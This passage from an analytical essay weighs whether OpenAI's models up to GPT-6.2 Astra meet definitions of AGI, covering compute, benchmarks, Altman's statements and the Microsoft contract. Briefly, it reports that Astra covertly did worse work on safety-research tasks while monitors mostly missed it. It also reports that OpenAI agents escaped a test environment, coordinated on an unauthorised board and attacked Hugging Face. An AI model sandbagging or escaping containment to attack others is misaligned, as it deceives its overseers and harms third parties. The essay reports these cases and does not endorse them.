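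Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, and the AI cloud company Together AI, replied the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He pointed out that people use existing chips inefficiently. Some leading training runs achieved only about 20% of their chips' rated speed, while older ones had reached 50%, and serving a model often uses even less. The models people were judging in late 2025 had also been trained on smaller and older clusters than those about to come online.

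Better use of chips gives Fu's argument only limited support by itself. Going from 20% to 100% utilization would be a fivefold gain, and nobody reaches 100%. If Dettmers is right that AGI needs exponentially more, a factor of five would only postpone the problem. Fu's point about larger clusters is stronger, and Astra's run on more than 100,000 GPUs is the sort of thing he had in mind. OpenAI has also been using its own models to improve the software that runs on Nvidia's chips, and Harris reports that Astra's Ultrafast mode produces text up to eight times as fast as the standard mode. But a fast mode can devote more of each chip to fewer users, so this isn't an eightfold gain in efficiency.

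Kaplan's disclosure is a bigger problem for Dettmers's argument than anything in Fu's reply. If most of Anthropic's progress over the past year came from algorithms, with training runs under 10²⁶, then AI could keep improving even if hardware stagnates. Dettmers could still be right about the chips. In that case, later versions would offer little that the H100 and GB200 don't, and the broadest reading of Altman's claim would be almost the same as the middle one. AGI would have to come from chips much like those of 2024 or from something entirely different.

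### Why build so much if current hardware is enough?

Serving a model to many people can take far more chips than creating it. That is much of the reason the 26 gigawatts of chip agreements, like Altman's $7 trillion plan, can be consistent with his claim that AGI is achievable with current hardware.

Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's Opus models uses about 450 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of a word, that it produces. Each parameter takes roughly two operations, so a token takes about 9 × 10¹¹ operations. In a hypothetical case where a hundred million people each have an agent that produces a million tokens a day, around twelve a second, the agents would together need 9 × 10²⁵ operations a day, almost as many as a whole Claude training run. At 40% of rated speed, this would occupy 2.6 million H100s permanently, while 100,000 could have trained the model in a month.

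Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run agents, counting all chips sold to date, rose faster, by an estimated 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI attributed this largely to newer chips and expected the pace to slow. Newer chips therefore greatly increase the number of agents the world can run, even if older ones could run the same agents at a higher cost.

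But some of the new capacity does go into creating better models. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labor to the power of 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. With the same labor, ten times the compute makes progress about 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are rough, but researchers do need chips to find out which of their ideas work. On this model, if OpenAI had stopped buying chips in October 2024, it would have kept improving its software, but more slowly. Its buildout is evidence that more machines bring AGI sooner, but we can't infer from it whether the old ones would eventually have been enough.

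## OpenAI's models since 2024, measured against the claim

By the time of the AMA, OpenAI had two yardsticks for progress toward AGI. The charter's definition asks whether AI outperforms people at most paid work while acting largely by itself. The other yardstick is a ladder of five levels, which Altman described in the Y Combinator interview. OpenAI had drawn it up, he said, because AGI had become a "badly overloaded word":

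1. Chatbots hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners work through problems.
3. Agents go off and do longer tasks, asking people for help when they need it.
4. Innovators explore something poorly understood over a long period and work out what is going on, as a scientist does.
5. Organizations do the same at the scale of a whole company.

Altman put o1 at level two and thought agents would come faster than people expected. He had long assumed that the step from agents to innovators would need new ideas, but by November 2024 he had begun to doubt that assumption.

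Altman didn't say which level counts as AGI. Level five is closest to the charter's definition, since a system that can run a company can presumably do most of the jobs in it. But the levels rank kinds of ability, while the charter's definition depends on how much of the economy's work a system can do, so a model could reach level four in mathematics long before it met that definition.

### From o1 to GPT-6.2 Astra

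OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024 and previewed its successor, o3, about two weeks later. The ARC Prize Foundation tested o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer the rule from a few examples. The model scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it could use 172 times as much computation. The improvement came from more inference compute, not a new kind of chip, which mildly supports the broader readings of Altman's claim.

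OpenAI also said o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured only about 10% for the version OpenAI released in April 2025. Both models are clearly reasoners, but the gap between the scores is a reason to prefer independent results where they exist.

The agents OpenAI released in 2025 were its first serious attempts at level three. Operator, released in January, used a web browser by looking at the screen and clicking. Deep research, released in February, searched the web and wrote long reports. Codex followed in May and worked on software projects, and ChatGPT agent, released in July, combined browsing with research. The agents were not very reliable at first. Operator's underlying model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, compared with about 72% for people.

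GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and switched automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning. It made reasoning available to ordinary ChatGPT users, but it did not reach a new level. Altman told reporters that it lacked an important ability, which was to keep learning from what it encountered in use. In October, on the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he said GPT-5 was the first model to show "a glimmer of AI doing new science" and that there was a chance GPT-6 would really do it.

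The early 2026 models were better agents. According to OpenAI, its staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, to debug the model's own training. GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 75.0% on an updated version of OSWorld, slightly above the human score. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were out by July. That month, Altman said GPT-5.6 was close to the threshold for AGI, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of a podcast.

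GPT-6 Astra, released in September, works directly inside other people's software. Axios reported that in OpenAI's demonstrations, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. It also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. For the first time, OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising a model's training. Astra was also the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it may be able to break into well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

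OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the biggest change was in computer use. Programmers used to write a connector for each program that an AI was to operate, and many programs had no way to attach one. He said in an interview, which 卜's *OpenAI总裁* summarises in Chinese, that Astra can use nearly all programs as a person does. This ability largely meets the description of level three.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and found it strong in science (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026).

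### The two predictions from the AMA

Altman's bold prediction for 2025 was "saturate all the benchmarks". OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, shows how far it had got by the end of the year:

| Test | What it contains | GPT-5.2's score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 92.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in real software | 80.0% |
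| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder visual puzzles | 52.9% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Very hard mathematics | 40.3% |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 14.6% |

Models scored at or near the maximum on the first two tests but far below it on the last three. The Remote Labor Index, another benchmark, gave AI agents real freelance projects such as architectural drawings and video animations. When Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published it in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. So the prediction was wrong, and the strictness of "all" is only part of the reason.

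In mathematics, at least, Altman was wrong mostly about timing, though, and was about nine months early on one of the hardest tests available. The best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

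Altman's other prediction, that agents would be the next breakthrough, had no date and has held up much better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length rose from about 40 minutes for o1 to 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, which is about four times as long. But a 50% success rate is far below what an employer would accept from staff, and software is among the things AI does best.

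Businesses adopted agents more slowly than the models improved. In a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025, 23% of respondents said their organizations were expanding the use of an agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39% were experimenting. In January 2025 Altman had written that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents did start doing work at some companies, but 2025 looks too early for a material change in output.

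In an August 2026 interview, summarised in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), Altman said he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry quickly and had underestimated the inertia of people and companies. He still clicks through his own email and keeps to-do lists by hand, although he has Codex. He attributed this partly to habit and partly to AI not yet having enough of the relevant context about a person's work. The second reason is a shortcoming of the product rather than of its users.

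### New mathematics and ordinary jobs

The case that OpenAI has reached level four is now strong, at least in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).

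In October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), five outside experts accepted the proof but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on.

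These results are better evidence than any benchmark score. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's creation and had access to many of its problems, so a sceptic could wonder whether some answers had leaked into training. That couldn't have happened with Erdős's conjecture, because nobody had an answer to it. The experts' complaint about credit weakens this evidence only slightly, because human mathematicians build on earlier work too. Altman's October 2025 guess about what GPT-6 might do for science also looks right, although the Erdős result came before GPT-6 was out.

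Mathematics is unusually suited to AI, however. A computer can check proofs reliably, so a model can practise as much as it needs to with accurate feedback. Few jobs provide feedback like that. A scientist must also decide which experiments are worth the money, and may wait months to find out that one was the wrong choice.

GDPval, a test OpenAI introduced in September 2025, comes closest to the charter's definition. Professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing plan. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. GPT-5 did at least as well as the expert in 38.8% of comparisons, GPT-5.2 in 70.9% and GPT-5.4 in 83.0%.

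GDPval is good evidence that models can do most of the pieces of office work, but much weaker evidence about whole jobs. The figures count ties as well as wins, while the charter says "outperform". Each task also comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas much of an office job consists of finding out what the task is, chasing the person who has the file, and noticing that last month's instructions no longer make sense.

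The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" creates another difficulty, because a business can't leave a model unsupervised for long if it does worse work without disclosing it, however capable the model is. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks when the instructions framed them as research into AI capabilities, but about 10% on matched tasks framed as safety research. Astra did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

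Experts who have thought about AGI for decades disagree about how much is missing. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularize the term, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. But doing an expert's work faster is a large part of outperforming the expert, so his first criticism is weaker than it sounds. The Yang–Mills proof, which came out the month after Musser's article, is hard to reconcile with his claim about creativity.

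Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet or use so much computing power. His objection is about efficiency, which the charter doesn't mention. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google took the opposite view and told Musser that the first large language models were already AGI, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. By his standard, AGI already existed when Altman made the hardware claim on Reddit, so the claim was true. But that standard considers only generality, not how well a system does a job.

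AI falls short most clearly at physical work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is impressive for a model built mainly for text, but a warehouse could not use a worker who failed that often. Altman said in July that robots were two or three years away from their "ChatGPT moment", as 龙 reported. The charter's definition, like Suleyman's, appears to include physical labor, since it makes no exception for it. If it does, OpenAI's models don't meet it, because they would have to outperform people at almost everything else to make up for falling short at nearly all physical work.

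As for level five, Altman told Cowen, the host of Conversations with Tyler, in October 2025 that AI would mostly run a whole division of OpenAI within "some small single-digit number of years". The most striking evidence since then came from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). Hundreds of agents can evidently organise themselves around a goal, but running a company also requires them to choose the goal its owners want, which these agents badly failed to do.

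I think OpenAI's models have reached level three, and level four in mathematics, but not level five or the charter's definition. Someone who excludes physical work and requires AGI to do tasks rather than whole jobs could reasonably call Astra AGI. Since OpenAI trained it on Blackwell chips, that person should also accept the broadest reading of Altman's claim, and probably the middle one.

### What Altman has said about AGI since

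In January 2025, two months after the AMA, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". This went further than his Reddit answer, which was only about hardware. It also seems to conflict with what he said about GPT-5 seven months later, because a company that knows how to build AGI should know how to make a model that keeps learning. Perhaps he thought OpenAI knew how but hadn't done it yet.

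In December 2025 Altman suggested that AGI might already have arrived. Windows Central reported that he complained nobody had properly defined the term and proposed that people agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by". He offered superintelligence as a replacement, defining it as a system that does a better job than any person, even one assisted by AI, as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory.

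The best-known statement appeared in February 2026 in *The Alchemist of AI*, Richard Nieva's Forbes profile of Altman. "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it," Altman told him. A few days later, Altman said he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". AGI would still need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", but probably not a big one, according to The Verge's post on the profile, *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. Blockchain.News' *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella Debate AGI Progress and OpenAI Microsoft Relationship* (2026) reports that Altman retracted the statement on social media after the profile came out. That must be a mistake, because The Verge quotes the retraction from the profile itself.

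In November 2024, Altman had begun to doubt that even level four needed breakthroughs. Fifteen months later, he thought AGI needed a lot of them. This was a retreat from his January 2025 claim to be confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, since it is hard to be confident of that while still waiting for a lot of breakthroughs. It doesn't contradict his hardware claim, because the breakthroughs could all be in software.

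Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was blunter, telling Forbes, "I don't think we are anywhere close to AGI," according to Blockchain.News. He didn't say in that quotation what he thought was missing. Like Suleyman, he had a commercial reason for caution, since the AGI clause was still in force.

Altman was optimistic again later in February, when he told an audience in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026). In July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, he said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026)). He meant that AI had begun to improve itself.

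Shortly before Astra's launch, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term". These quotations may not be exact, because they come from *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a post that an AI wrote from press reports, mainly the Guardian's. The remarks are consistent with what he had said in December, and they are his latest known position on the term.

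Within about nine months, Altman said that AGI had already arrived, that it was nearly here, that it needed many breakthroughs, that it was close, and that the term was irrelevant. He may have changed his mind each time, but he was more likely using different definitions. Either way, his statements don't establish whether OpenAI has built AGI.

### The Microsoft clause and Brockman's "AGI era"

For years a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. Under its contract with Microsoft, OpenAI could limit Microsoft's access to its future technology once its systems reached AGI, and Microsoft fought to remove the clause (OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get*). Under a later version, an independent panel would have decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI, according to iClarified (2026). On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process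 remained the same.

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the arrangement. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The share is 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Willison (2026), who compared the February and April statements, took the phrase about progress to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, interpreted it the same way.

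At the press briefing for Astra in September, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios reported that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to judge whether Astra qualifies. In the interview that 卜 summarised, he said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the next one.

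OpenAI has not formally declared AGI, and it no longer has much reason to. Siegler concluded that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term because doing so no longer had any downside, which seems right. Under the old contract, a declaration would have been worth taking seriously because it would have had to withstand review by an independent panel and a dispute with OpenAI's largest partner. Brockman gave his welcome at a press briefing, without either of those checks.
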